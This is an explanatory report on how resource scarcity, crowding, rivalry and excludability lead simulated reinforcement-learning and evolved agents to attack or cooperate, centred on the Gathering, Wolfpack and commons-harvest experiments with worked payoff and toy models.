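# How Resource Scarcity and Crowding in Training Environments Make AI Agents Compete or Cooperate

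## What scarcity, crowding and rivalry mean in a simulated world

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained many pairs of simulated agents that shared a patch of apples. Each agent could fire a beam that knocked the other out of the game for a while. The agents learned to gather peacefully when apples grew back very fast and to shoot at each other when apples grew back slowly, even though only apples earned them a reward.

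Results of this kind come from several fields. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several learning programs share one world. Researchers in artificial life and evolutionary robotics breed programs or robots over many generations, and more recently others have put language models into simulated societies. Researchers in all these fields ask which features of a shared world lead agents to attack, shut out or outrace one another, and which lead them to cooperate. The usual answer, "scarcity", covers conditions as different as slow-growing apples, a packed map, a jammed corridor and a locked store. Each can occur without the others, and there is no obvious reason to expect agents to behave the same way in all of them.

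### Agents, policies and training environments

An agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the learned or evolved rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In most of this research the policy is a neural network, a set of simple connected units whose connection strengths are adjusted in training. The training environment is everything the agent encounters while its policy is still changing, including the map, the way apples regrow, the events that earn reward, and the other agents. In the apple game, each agent learns on its own and treats the other as part of the environment. So the designer sets some of the conditions, such as the growth rate, while the other agents create the rest and keep changing them as they learn.

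Reinforcement learning is training in which actions that led to reward become more likely. The apple-gatherers use a version called Q-learning. For an observation o and an action a, the agent holds an estimate Q(o, a) of all the reward it will collect from then on. It acts, receives a reward r and a new observation o′, and corrects the estimate:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

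α sets the size of the correction, and the "max" selects the next action a′ with the highest estimated value. The discount γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Leibo and colleagues set it to 0.99 per step by default, so an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 times as much as an apple now. A trained agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally acts at random, which leads it to try things it otherwise never would.

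The formula shows how an agent can learn to value shooting even though a shot itself earns no reward (r = 0). If a hit removes the rival and the agent then gathers more apples, its estimates for situations without a rival go up, and the "max" term passes part of that value back to the shot. If apples are so plentiful that the agent could not gather them any faster alone, there is no extra value to pass back.

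Artificial evolution is another way for payoffs to shape behavior. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes the process. Each robot in a population has a genome, a string of characters that sets the connection strengths in its neural network. The first genomes are random. Experimenters let each robot act, score it with a fitness function, copy the genomes of the best scorers, recombine them in pairs and add random mutations. They then test the new generation in the same way. In one experiment, the fitness function favored efficient movement through a looping maze, and most of the robots were driving without collisions in under 100 generations. They also evolved to drive at about half their top speed, though the experimenters hadn't specified this, because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and faster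 robots hit the walls.

Fitness can be explicit, a score that the experimenter computes, or implicit, determined by which agents survive to leave copies. The two can favor different behavior. *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* is about a case in which the task calls for behavior at odds with the environment.

Reinforcement learning and evolution differ in when they make agents compete. A reinforcement learner is trained to increase its own reward, so a neighbor's gain hurts it only if that gain takes something away from it. Evolutionary selection compares agents with one another. If the next generation has a fixed number of places, those places are scarce even when food is abundant, and an agent can improve its chances of getting one by making others do worse. Experimenters can reduce this competition by giving every member of a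 group the same score. The group members' relatedness also matters. It measures how much more likely two agents are to share the same evolved genes or code than two drawn at random from the population. When relatedness is high, an agent that helps its neighbor is partly helping copies of its own genome.

### Scarcity, crowding and congestion

A resource is scarce when the agents present could together use more of it than the environment supplies. For example, ten apples a minute are scarce for two agents if each can pick eight a minute, but not if each can pick only four.

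Robbins (1932), in *The Subject-Matter of Economics*, defined the whole discipline by this relation between ends and limited means, and used an isolated man, Robinson Crusoe, to show that it does not require a society. Crusoe wants both income and leisure but has too little time for all he would like of each, so he has to choose. Floreano and Keller report an experiment in which a lone wheeled robot explores a square arena on a simulated battery that runs flat after 50 cycles of sensing and moving. The trial lasts 150 cycles, so the robot has to return to its charging spot at least twice to keep going to the end. Energy is scarce for this robot even though it has no competitor. Scarcity therefore cannot by itself explain a fight, which also requires another agent drawing on the same supply.

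Time is also scarce, and aggression takes time away from gathering. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, use a similar beam in a game about a shared orchard. Firing it carries no penalty, but the attacker picks nothing during the steps it spends chasing and aiming.

Crowding means many agents per unit of space or of resource. It often brings scarcity, but the two can be separated. On a map with 10 agents and 100 apples, halving the apples or doubling the agents leaves five apples per agent, but doubling the agents also gives each one about twice as many neighbors to collide with, avoid or attack. If the experimenter doubles the map's area along with the population and still supplies 100 apples, the density returns to its original level while each agent still has five apples. Without a control like this,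 an experimenter who varies only the number of agents changes both density and resources per agent, and cannot tell which mattered. Where agents can die or a resource stock can collapse, crowding is also limited by the carrying capacity, which is the number of agents the environment can sustain indefinitely.

Congestion is the loss that arises when more agents use something at once than it can serve. Suppose a narrow road takes each driver x/1000 minutes when x drivers are on it. With 500 drivers the trip takes half a minute, and with 1,000 it takes a full minute. The drivers don't use up the road, which is as good as before once they leave. The OECD's *Managing Urban Traffic Congestion* (2007) says that the term has no single accepted definition and gives it two senses. In the physical sense, vehicles get in each other's way as demand for road space nears capacity. The relative sense depends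 on what drivers expect of the road. The physical sense is the workable one for simulated agents, because an experimenter can count the steps they lose to waiting and collisions. Congestion also needs a different remedy from a food shortage. If a doorway admits one robot at a time, it will jam even when the room behind it holds more food than all the robots could eat, so adding food won't help.

### Rivalry, excludability and the four kinds of goods

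A resource, such as an apple, is rival if one agent's use leaves less of it for others. Facts are not rival. *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (Romer, 1990) gives the example of two former Du Pont employees who threatened to reveal the company's trade secrets for making Lycra. Du Pont could still use the process even if others learned it. Likewise, an agent in a simulated orchard that signals the apples' location to another agent still has that information afterwards. It may end up with fewer apples, because the two agents then compete for them.

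Rivalry and scarcity are separate properties, and a good can have either without the other. Air is rival because no two people can breathe the same lungful at the same moment, but Robbins counts it as a free good because there is ordinarily so much that using some means giving up nothing. Shakespeare's plays are nonrival because any number of companies can stage the same play without wearing it out, but a perpetual copyright would make their use scarce. A designer can likewise make information scarce in a simulation by restricting access to it.

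Excludability is the other property that matters. A resource is excludable to the extent that an agent can keep others from it. Exclusion is the act itself, by force, blocking or walls. Romer's example of a good that is both rival and excludable is a car. The space the car occupies at a shopping center is just as rival, but its user has a much harder time enforcing a claim to it. Rivalry and excludability together give a grid of four kinds of goods:

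| | Easy to keep others out | Hard to keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good: a car; apples in a walled cell that only one agent can enter | Common-pool resource: a fishery; an open apple patch |
| **Use leaves as much, or nearly as much** | Club good: a swimming pool; copy-protected software | Public good: basic science; a beacon that every robot in the arena can see |

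Rivalry and excludability both come in degrees, and a resource can move from one category to another. A second swimmer barely affects how much the first can enjoy a pool, but the fortieth spoils it for everyone else. An open road is close to a public good at midnight. At rush hour, each car takes space that another could have used, so the road behaves like a common-pool resource until the jam clears. A toll gate would bring it closer to a club good.

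In a simulation, excludability depends heavily on what the designer lets the agents do. A wall or a longer beam can turn an open patch of apples into one that a single agent can hold, without any change to the apples themselves. Perolat and colleagues describe how a fence makes the resource a private good and gives its owner a reason to spare the stock, since the owner will get all the future harvest. They also found that an agent alone on a small map learned to harvest without destroying its supply. Exclusion also makes hoarding possible, which means taking or holding more than one can currently use.

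The grid gives some rough expectations. If a good is nonrival, an agent rewarded only for using it gains little by driving others off. If the good is rival and nobody can guard it, agents gain by getting there first and taking a lot. If it is rival and an agent can guard it, attacking and patrolling may be worth the time they take. Supplies can be short in all three worlds, so scarcity alone is not enough to predict conflict.

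### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma each agent gains by acting selfishly, though all would do better if none did. The simplest version has two agents, each of which either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. When one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

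1. R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

Their Prisoner's Dilemma has R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4. In each cell the first number is the agent's own payoff:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
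|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that defects earns 4 instead of 3 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is better either way, so two agents that both reason like this earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 by cooperating. If they took turns exploiting each other, they would average 2 each, which is still less than they would earn from steady cooperation.

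The two halves of the fourth condition are called greed and fear. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both equal 1 in the example. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses the words only for these payoff differences, not for feelings, which is the only sensible usage when the players are programs. The Prisoner's Dilemma always has both, because its payoffs run T > R > P > S. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* contrasts it with the Stag Hunt, which runs R > T > P > S, so only fear gives a reason to defect. In a third game, Chicken, with R = 3, T = 4, S = 1 and P = 0, only greed does.

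Changing the environment changes these numbers. In an apple patch, T is roughly what an agent collects after knocking out a peaceful neighbor, and R is what it collects with the neighbor still there. If apples regrow faster than both agents can pick them, removing the neighbor adds nothing to the harvest and wastes time, so greed disappears.

In a simulated world, however, no single action counts as cooperating or defecting. An agent turns, walks, waits and fires, and "cooperative" can at most describe its whole policy. Leibo and colleagues therefore measure a behavior, such as how often a policy fires the beam, and set two thresholds. They count policies below the lower threshold as cooperative, policies above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither. They then have the policies play each other many times and average the rewards to get R, P, S and T. If these values satisfy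 the four conditions, the researchers call the game a sequential social dilemma. The thresholds are a judgment call, but the payoffs are measured, which is an advantage over writing down a matrix and assuming that the world fits it.

When more than two agents share a stock that regrows, the dilemma depends on how the loss from harvesting is divided. Perolat and colleagues give the standard economic rule that an agent keeps harvesting as long as its own gain from one more unit exceeds its share of the damage. Suppose that picking an apple now gains an agent 1 apple but leaves the group with 3 fewer apples later, with the loss spread evenly. A lone agent bears the full loss of 3 and should wait. Two agents lose 1.5 each and should still wait. With four agents, the share falls to 0.75, and each does better by picking. Adding agents changes the incentive even though the apples and their growth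 rate stay the same.

### Selecting a disposition and triggering a reaction

Suppose agents fight in an orchard with few apples but not in one with many. There are at least two possible explanations. Shortage during training may have selected for a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way that persists when the environment changes. Or the agents may be reacting to the current shortage. Their trained policy would then contain a rule such as "fire if few apples are in view", and the same agents would be peaceful in a richer orchard.

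The battery-powered robot shows both an immediate reaction to scarcity and the slower selection that shaped it. After 200 generations, the best robots explored widely and turned for home only when about 10% of their charge remained. A low battery would make any robot with that policy turn back within seconds, but selection over generations produced the policy, including the threshold. Perolat and colleagues saw a similar threshold move during training. Their agents first learned to shoot rivals when apples were very scarce, then did so even as apples became more abundant. An observer who saw only the early agents would have called the shooting a reaction to shortage, but that description would have become less accurate as training continued.

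To tell whether shortage in training leaves a disposition or the current supply triggers the behavior, an experimenter has to train some agents in plenty and others in shortage, stop all learning, and test both groups in both worlds. If the groups behave differently in the same world, training left a disposition. If one group changes its behavior between worlds, it is responding to the current supply. Both can be true. Learning has to stop because an agent that keeps learning during the test may be acquiring a new policy.

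Many experiments measure agents only in the world that trained them, so they cannot show whether the agents' behavior would persist under other conditions. The main aggression results for the apple patch come from experiments of this kind. But the same researchers also took policies trained under plentiful and harsh conditions and matched them in a common game. If the two sets of policies had played alike, all four payoffs would have been equal and there would have been no dilemma. Dilemmas did appear, most of them Prisoner's Dilemmas, so some difference in behavior must have outlasted the training conditions, at least within the same small game.

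In simulations with language models, the model has usually finished its training, mostly on text, before it encounters the simulated shortage. If its behavior then changes, the experiment has identified a trigger but not what in the earlier training produced the reaction.

An operator can deal with a reaction that scarcity triggers by keeping supplies adequate wherever the agent works, but the reaction may return if they run short. A disposition learned in training would persist even where supplies are adequate, so changing it would require changing the training.

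## When shortage makes attacking a rival worthwhile

Gathering, the apple game by Leibo and colleagues, has two settings that they could change separately. One is how many steps an apple takes to reappear after an agent picks it, which determines the supply. The other is how many steps an agent stays out of the game after the beam hits it twice. The map always has the same size and two agents, so changing the regrowth time changes scarcity without changing crowding.

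### The Gathering experiment

Each apple is worth 1 point, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. On every step, an agent can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire, or stand still. It sees only the part of the map up to 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side, with itself shown in blue and its rival in red. From this view, a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each estimates the value of each of the eight actions.

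Training lasted 40 million steps. The share of actions the agents chose at random started at 100% and fell steadily to 10%. An agent picking at random among eight actions fires the beam on about one step in eight, so the agents were using it from the start. They still had to learn how to aim it and whether aiming was worth the time.

The researchers measured aggression as the number of shots an agent fired, including misses, divided by the number of steps during which both agents were in play.

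Long removals made the agents more aggressive, just as slow-growing apples did. The differences between conditions appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where beam use changed later, it almost always rose. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict-cost", which is slightly confusing because agents fought more when it was higher. A long removal hurts the victim but gives the attacker more time alone with the apples.

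### What an attack is worth

A toy model gives a rough idea of how the incentive to attack depends on supply. It was made for this report, not taken from Leibo and colleagues, and includes little beyond the trade-off between time and apples.

Suppose that s apples appear per step and that one agent can pick at most h = 0.5 per step. An agent alone collects min(h, s) per step, meaning whichever of the two is smaller. Two agents sharing the orchard collect min(h, s/2) each. An attack takes 5 steps of aiming, during which the attacker picks nothing, and then removes the rival for 25 steps. The net gain in apples, compared with sharing peacefully for the same 30 steps, is

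25 × [min(h, s) − min(h, s/2)] − 5 × min(h, s/2)

| Supply per step (s) | Each agent's take per step, sharing | Take per step, alone | Extra apples over 25 steps | Apples forgone while aiming | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.25 | +1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 6.25 | 1.25 | +5.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.25 | −1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.50 | −2.5 |

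The gain from attacking is largest at a supply of 0.5, where one agent can pick everything that grows and a rival takes half of it. When supply is lower, the attacker still doubles its take per step, but there are fewer apples to win. When supply is higher, the attacker can't pick all the apples its rival leaves behind.

The gain falls to zero at a supply of about 0.83. Two agents could together use 1.0, so apples are still scarce between 0.83 and 1.0, but attacking isn't worthwhile. Attacking is worthwhile over a wider range of supply when a hit removes the rival for longer. If a hit removed the rival for 100 steps, the gain would reach zero at a supply of about 0.95, and the gain at a supply of 0.5 would rise from 5 apples to almost 24. If the removal lasted no longer than the aiming, attacking would never be worthwhile.

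The experimental results match the model on two points. Agents shot more when removal lasted longer, and they had no reason to shoot when apples were very abundant. Leibo and colleagues explain the second result with the same reasoning used in the model.

In the model, the gain from attacking shrinks again as apples become very scarce, whereas in the experiment beam use kept rising with scarcity. Two explanations are plausible, though neither has been tested directly. First, a Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, however small its lead. At every supply up to 0.5, the attacker in the model ends its 30 steps with two-thirds more apples than it would have had by sharing, so attacking is the better choice at 0.1 as well as at 0.5. Second, beam use measures how often an agent fires, not how much it gains, and an agent in a nearly bare orchard has little else to do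 with a step.

### Economic defendability

In 1964, Brown's *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* used this trade-off to explain why some birds defend large feeding territories while others defend only a nest, or nothing. Brown argued that natural selection favors aggression over a resource when two conditions hold. First, there must be competition, meaning that there is less of the resource than would be best for all the birds using it. Second, the resource must be economically defendable, meaning that the benefit to a bird of defending it outweighs the lost time, energy and opportunities and the risk of injury. Brown insisted that the advantage must go to the individual bird, not the population. The agents in Gathering likewise each learn from their own reward.

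Brown's examples show that neither competition for food nor the ability to guard it is enough on its own to produce a feeding territory. Brandt's cormorants take all their food from the sea, where defending a feeding area is impractical. Brown argues that no amount of competition for fish would lead them to evolve a feeding territory, though they do defend a few feet around the nest. Sage grouse could guard a patch of food, but in the population he discusses food wasn't short in the breeding season, so guarding it would be a net loss. The males instead fight over places on a communal display ground, where the females come to mate.

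Brown also describes how aggression can benefit bay-breasted warblers even when an outbreak of spruce budworm gives them more food than they need. If there are many warblers, aggressive birds can gain by keeping others out of breeding space. The same could happen among evolving agents that have plenty of food but compete for places in the next generation.

Later ecologists used the theory to predict that animals should defend food most when it is moderately abundant. *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds* (Rousseu, Charette and Bélisle, 2014) explains that when food is sparse, an animal needs an area too large to patrol, and when food is extremely abundant, chasing others away wastes energy. The study's data, from 45 feeders in Quebec, don't show this pattern. Stronger sugar solution had no apparent effect on how well a bird could defend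 a feeder, and birds had less exclusive use of the richer feeders.

Male fruit flies fight most over an intermediate amount of food. In *How Food Controls Aggression in Drosophila*, Lim, Eyjólfsdóttir and colleagues (2014) put pairs of males in an arena with a food patch of varying size and counted their lunges at each other. Fighting increased as the patch grew from nothing to 707 square millimeters, then fell as it grew to 2,376. A larger patch is also harder to defend, which could by itself explain the fall, so the researchers kept the largest patch and diluted its food to 30%, leaving about as much nutrition as in the 707-square-millimeter patch. Fighting returned to the level seen on the smaller patch, which showed that the greater amount of food had reduced the fighting, not the larger area.

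Some field evidence also supports the part of the curve where aggression rises with food supply. *Cavity nesting birds show behavioural plasticity to simulated territorial intrusions* reports that chickadees and nuthatches responded more aggressively to intruders when a beetle outbreak gave them more food, though it describes the evidence as weak to moderate.

Unlike the toy agents, animals that attack a rival risk injury and use energy in the chase, and these losses don't shrink along with the food supply. Suppose that each attack in the toy model also makes the attacker lose the equivalent of 2 apples, whatever the supply. Attacking is then worthwhile only at supplies between 0.2 and 0.7, so agents in the poorest orchards stop attacking. Gathering has no such penalty, which may be part of the reason its agents fought hardest when apples were scarcest. Repeating the experiment with a penalty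 for every shot would be a simple way to test this.

### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents while keeping the game the same. Agents with a higher discount factor γ, which gives later rewards more weight, attacked more, probably because shooting brings no apples right away and only improves the chance of collecting them later.

In the toy model with a supply of 0.5, an attacker loses 0.25 apples per step for 5 steps and then gains 0.25 per step for 25. Discounting at γ = 0.99 reduces the net gain from 5 apples to about 4. At γ = 0.85, the early loss outweighs the later gain, so attacking is no longer worthwhile. In the richest orchards, even the agents with the higher discount factor didn't learn to attack.

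Agents learned from a store of recent experience, which held 100,000 steps by default. Agents with a store ten times larger attacked less. The researchers think more experience of the rival helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps it aim.

Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) report in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a plain-language summary of the research, that agents with larger networks fired more at every level of scarcity. An agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to shoot the rival it has to track a moving target and line up with it, which takes a more complex policy.

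In Wolfpack, the other game in the same paper, more capable agents cooperated more, so greater capability does not always make agents more aggressive.

### Why most of the dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas

Leibo and colleagues built the payoff matrices for Gathering by treating policies trained with abundant apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. For each combination of regrowth time and removal time, they had pairs of these policies play one episode at a time until the average rewards settled.

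Most of the matrices that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, because greed and fear were both positive. Greed is positive because an aggressive agent can remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. Fear is positive because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone in the orchard, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

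The toy model produces the same structure. Take a supply of 0.7 and a round of 30 steps. Two peaceful agents collect 0.35 apples per step each, or 10.5 in all. An agent that attacks a peaceful rival gets nothing for 5 steps and then 0.5 per step for 25, which makes 12.5. Its victim collects 2.5 apples before the hit and none after it. If both agents attack and each wins half the time, they average 6.25. These are the agent's own payoffs:

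| | Rival is peaceful | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is peaceful** | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| **Agent attacks** | 12.5 | 6.25 |

An agent does better by attacking whatever its rival does. Attacking instead of staying peaceful raises its payoff by 2 if the rival is peaceful (greed) and by 3.75 if the rival attacks (fear). Yet two attackers end up with much less than two peaceful agents.

If the supply in the toy model rises to 0.9, peaceful agents collect 13.5 each and the other three numbers stay the same. An agent now loses by attacking a peaceful rival, so greed is gone. But fear is still 3.75, because an agent under attack does better by shooting back. With fear but no greed, the game is now a Stag Hunt.

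A two-by-two matrix covers only two agents, so for larger groups *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines the same kind of dilemma with a Schelling diagram, which plots the average return from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other agents that cooperate. Fear means that defectors do better than cooperators when few others cooperate, and greed means that they do better when many others cooperate.

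### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two agents called wolves chase a third, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. Leibo and colleagues justify the higher reward by explaining that a lone wolf can kill the prey but may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can protect it better. Defecting means hunting alone, and the researchers measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture.

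Wolves captured prey together more often when the bonus for a joint capture or the radius was larger. Sometimes the wolves found each other first and then hunted as a pair. Other times, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before capturing it. The payoff matrices, built in the same way as for Gathering, included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken.

In Wolfpack, larger networks made the wolves more cooperative. Hunting alone is the simpler policy because a lone wolf can ignore its partner, while a joint hunt requires two moving agents to coordinate. So in both games, agents with larger networks more often chose the behavior that was harder to learn, which was shooting in Gathering and joint hunting in Wolfpack. Both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas, but a payoff matrix can't show this difference between them because it leaves out how hard each policy is to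 learn.

Each of the other two changes to the agents shifted defection in the same direction in both games. Agents that gave later rewards more weight defected more, and agents with a larger store of experience defected less. In Wolfpack, more experience gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

Shortage should lead to attacks only where removing a rival raises an agent's own reward. This can happen in Gathering when apples are scarce, because every apple the rival picks is one that the agent could have had. In a joint hunt, however, a partner makes each capture worth more. If prey became rarer, two wolves that hunt together would both earn less, but either would earn even less after driving the other away.

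Wolfpack doesn't directly test whether shortage makes attacking a rival worthwhile. Its experiments varied the bonus and the radius but not the supply of prey, and they measured lone hunting rather than attacks. The support for this idea comes from reasoning about the payoffs and from the Gathering result, where aggression disappeared once removing the rival brought no extra apples. A direct test would reduce the supply of prey and record whether wolves ever used a weapon on each other.

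### Larger groups, different weapons and shared rewards

Gathering is a small experiment, with two agents that have tiny networks and an attack action that the designers built in. Later studies have changed each of these features, but usually several at once, so they extend the original more than they replicate it.

Two early studies used far more agents. *MAgent (2017)* describes a platform for training very large numbers of agents. In a demonstration, agents can eat a limited supply of food or kill one another to monopolize it. The trained agents rushed for the food first, then tried to kill each other when they came close. *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients (2018)* uses a similar game called Survivor, in which killing carries a small penalty. A population of 225 agents gathered food without killing, but in a population of 630, the agents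 near the food rushed in to eat while those farther away formed groups and attacked others.

The split within the larger population fits the toy model well, because an agent with no food in sight gives up almost nothing by spending its time on an attack. The comparison between 225 and 630 agents is harder to interpret, because the larger population had both less food per agent and less space. Agents also fought in the twelve-agent orchard of Perolat and colleagues, but there they could destroy the food supply by overharvesting.

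The results also depend on how the weapon works. In the version of Gathering used in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response (2021)*, two agents could originally hit each other with the beam in the same step. Some agents stunned each other repeatedly, so that neither could collect anything, and the researchers removed the rule. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) let evolving agents kill each other. A dead agent drops the resources it was carrying, and its killer can eat them. This gives an agent a reason to attack even when there is no patch of food to fight over, whereas an attacker in Gathering gains only what its rival would have picked later.

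The most recent work on Gathering changes who receives the reward. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had each of two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write a program that controlled all ten agents in a large version of the game. Apples took 25 steps to grow back, and two hits removed an agent for 25 steps. Each model revised its program three times based on feedback about how it had scored. In one condition, the feedback was only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also included measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, though the instructions were still to maximize reward.

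With the additional measures, the models wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never fired, whereas with the average reward alone they wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. The total harvest barely differed. Groups running Claude's programs collected 3.53 apples per step with the additional measures and 3.47 without them, and groups running Gemini's collected 4.59 and 4.58.

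Combat brings no benefit under this scoring, because taking an apple from another agent doesn't raise the average. Gallego (2026) states in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* that when one program controls every agent, the conflict between individual and group interest is replaced by a coordination problem. That paper used a four-agent version of Gathering and let an AI research agent redesign the process by which a language model wrote the programs. Optimizing only the total harvest led the agents to divide the apples nearly equally.

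These results fit the argument about incentives, since the agents shared a limited supply but gained nothing from removing one another. They are weaker evidence of how Gathering would turn out today if modern agents each kept their own apples. Testing that would require separately rewarded agents with much larger networks, and apples that grow back at different speeds. Gallego's experiments keep the same regrowth time and the same shared program throughout.

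## Crowding on a resource that regrows

In Gathering, every apple grows back after a fixed delay, so two greedy agents can run short of apples but cannot stop them from growing back. Perolat and colleagues removed this safeguard in their commons game, which later researchers often call Harvest. Its apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. Adding agents can therefore reduce the total harvest as well as each agent's share of it.

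### Stock and flow

The stock of a renewable resource is the amount present at a given moment, such as the fish in a lake. The flow is what growth adds over a period. If harvesters take only the flow, the stock stays the same and they can keep harvesting indefinitely. If they take more, the stock shrinks, which also changes the flow.

Fishery economists often describe this link with a logistic curve, in which a stock of x fish grows each year by

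r x (1 − x/K)

Here K is the largest stock the lake can hold and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. Growth is greatest when the stock is half of K, because a smaller stock has fewer fish to breed and a larger one has less room to grow. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) credits the curve to Schaefer (1954) and pairs it with Gordon's (1954) argument that when anyone may fish, competition eliminates the surplus that coordinated fishers could have kept.

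Suppose K is 1,000 and r is 0.4, so that growth peaks at 100 fish a year. Three boats that each catch 30 fish a year can fish forever. A fourth boat with the same catch raises the total to 120, which is more than the lake can replace at any stock size, so the four boats will eventually empty it even though none of them catches more than 30 a year.

### How a patch of apples runs out

In the commons game, the chance that an apple reappears on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The average wait is 1 divided by that chance.

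| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

For simplicity, suppose a patch has eight spots, all close enough to count as neighbors of one another. The flow for the whole patch is the number of empty spots times the chance that each one regrows.

| Apples left | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
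|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty spots | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| New apples per step | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0 |

An agent that picks one apple every 10 steps takes 0.1 apples per step. The stock settles at around seven apples, and the agent collects about 100 over 1,000 steps. Four agents picking at the same pace take 0.4 apples per step, which is more than the patch can regrow at any stock level. On average, they empty the patch in just under 40 steps after collecting about 15 apples in total, and nothing grows there for the rest of the episode.

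Two agents take 0.2 apples per step, which the patch can replace when it has six apples. But regrowth is random, and a run of bad luck could leave only two apples. Regrowth would then drop to 0.06 apples per step, and the agents would soon take the last apples.

If one of the four agents stopped picking, the other three would still take 0.3 per step, leaving no margin. The agent that held back would give up its apples and probably lose the patch as well. Perolat and colleagues make the same point about the full game, where even an agent that recognized the trap could not escape it by holding back alone.

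### Twelve learners and four measures

In the main experiment, twelve agents shared a large open map, designed so that one agent couldn't pick all the apples but several harvesting at once easily could. Each agent learned separately by Q-learning and earned 1 point per apple. One hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps.

A single agent's reward gives little information about the group, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures, averaged over episodes. In the formulas, N is the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode and Rᵢ the total reward of agent i.

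- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step: U = Σᵢ Rᵢ / T.
- Equality compares every pair of agents: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ). It is 1 if all agents collect the same amount, and 1/12 if one agent out of twelve collects everything.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect apples: S = (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i is rewarded. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500. A group that strips the map in 200 steps can't score above 200.
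- Peace is the average number of agents in play: P = (NT − X) / T, where X is the total number of steps that agents spend removed from the game. It is 12 if nobody is hit.

Unlike the aggression measure in Gathering, peace isn't affected by shots that miss.

### Naïvety, tragedy and maturity

At first the agents moved at random and picked apples when they came across them, which left plenty to regrow. Over about 900 episodes they learned to head for the densest patches. They also quickly learned not to shoot, since shooting brought no benefit while apples were plentiful. Perolat and colleagues call this phase "naïvety", and the harvest during it was close to the highest the group ever reached.

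In the next phase, "tragedy", the agents had become skilled enough to pick apples faster than they regrew. At the worst point, the apples ran out about halfway through each episode. The agents then collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start of training, when they acted randomly.

"Maturity" began around episode 1,500. The agents first shot each other when apples were very scarce, and later also when apples were more plentiful. The number of agents in play fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels.

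The harvest recovered because agents can't pick apples while they are out of the game. If agents play for an average of 50 steps between hits and then sit out for 25, each is present two-thirds of the time, so twelve agents put about as much pressure on the apples as eight would. If they last only 25 steps between hits, the pressure falls to that of about six. *Gossip Agents* (2026) likewise describes the result as sustainability through the exclusion of competitors, with no voluntary restraint.

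Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam. These agents often used up the apples before the episode ended, and sustainability ended up considerably lower than in the version with the beam. This supports the explanation that the beam preserves apples by lowering the population, but aiming it also takes time away from picking, and it can keep rivals out of an area. A better test would drop the beam and instead remove agents at random for the same share of the time.

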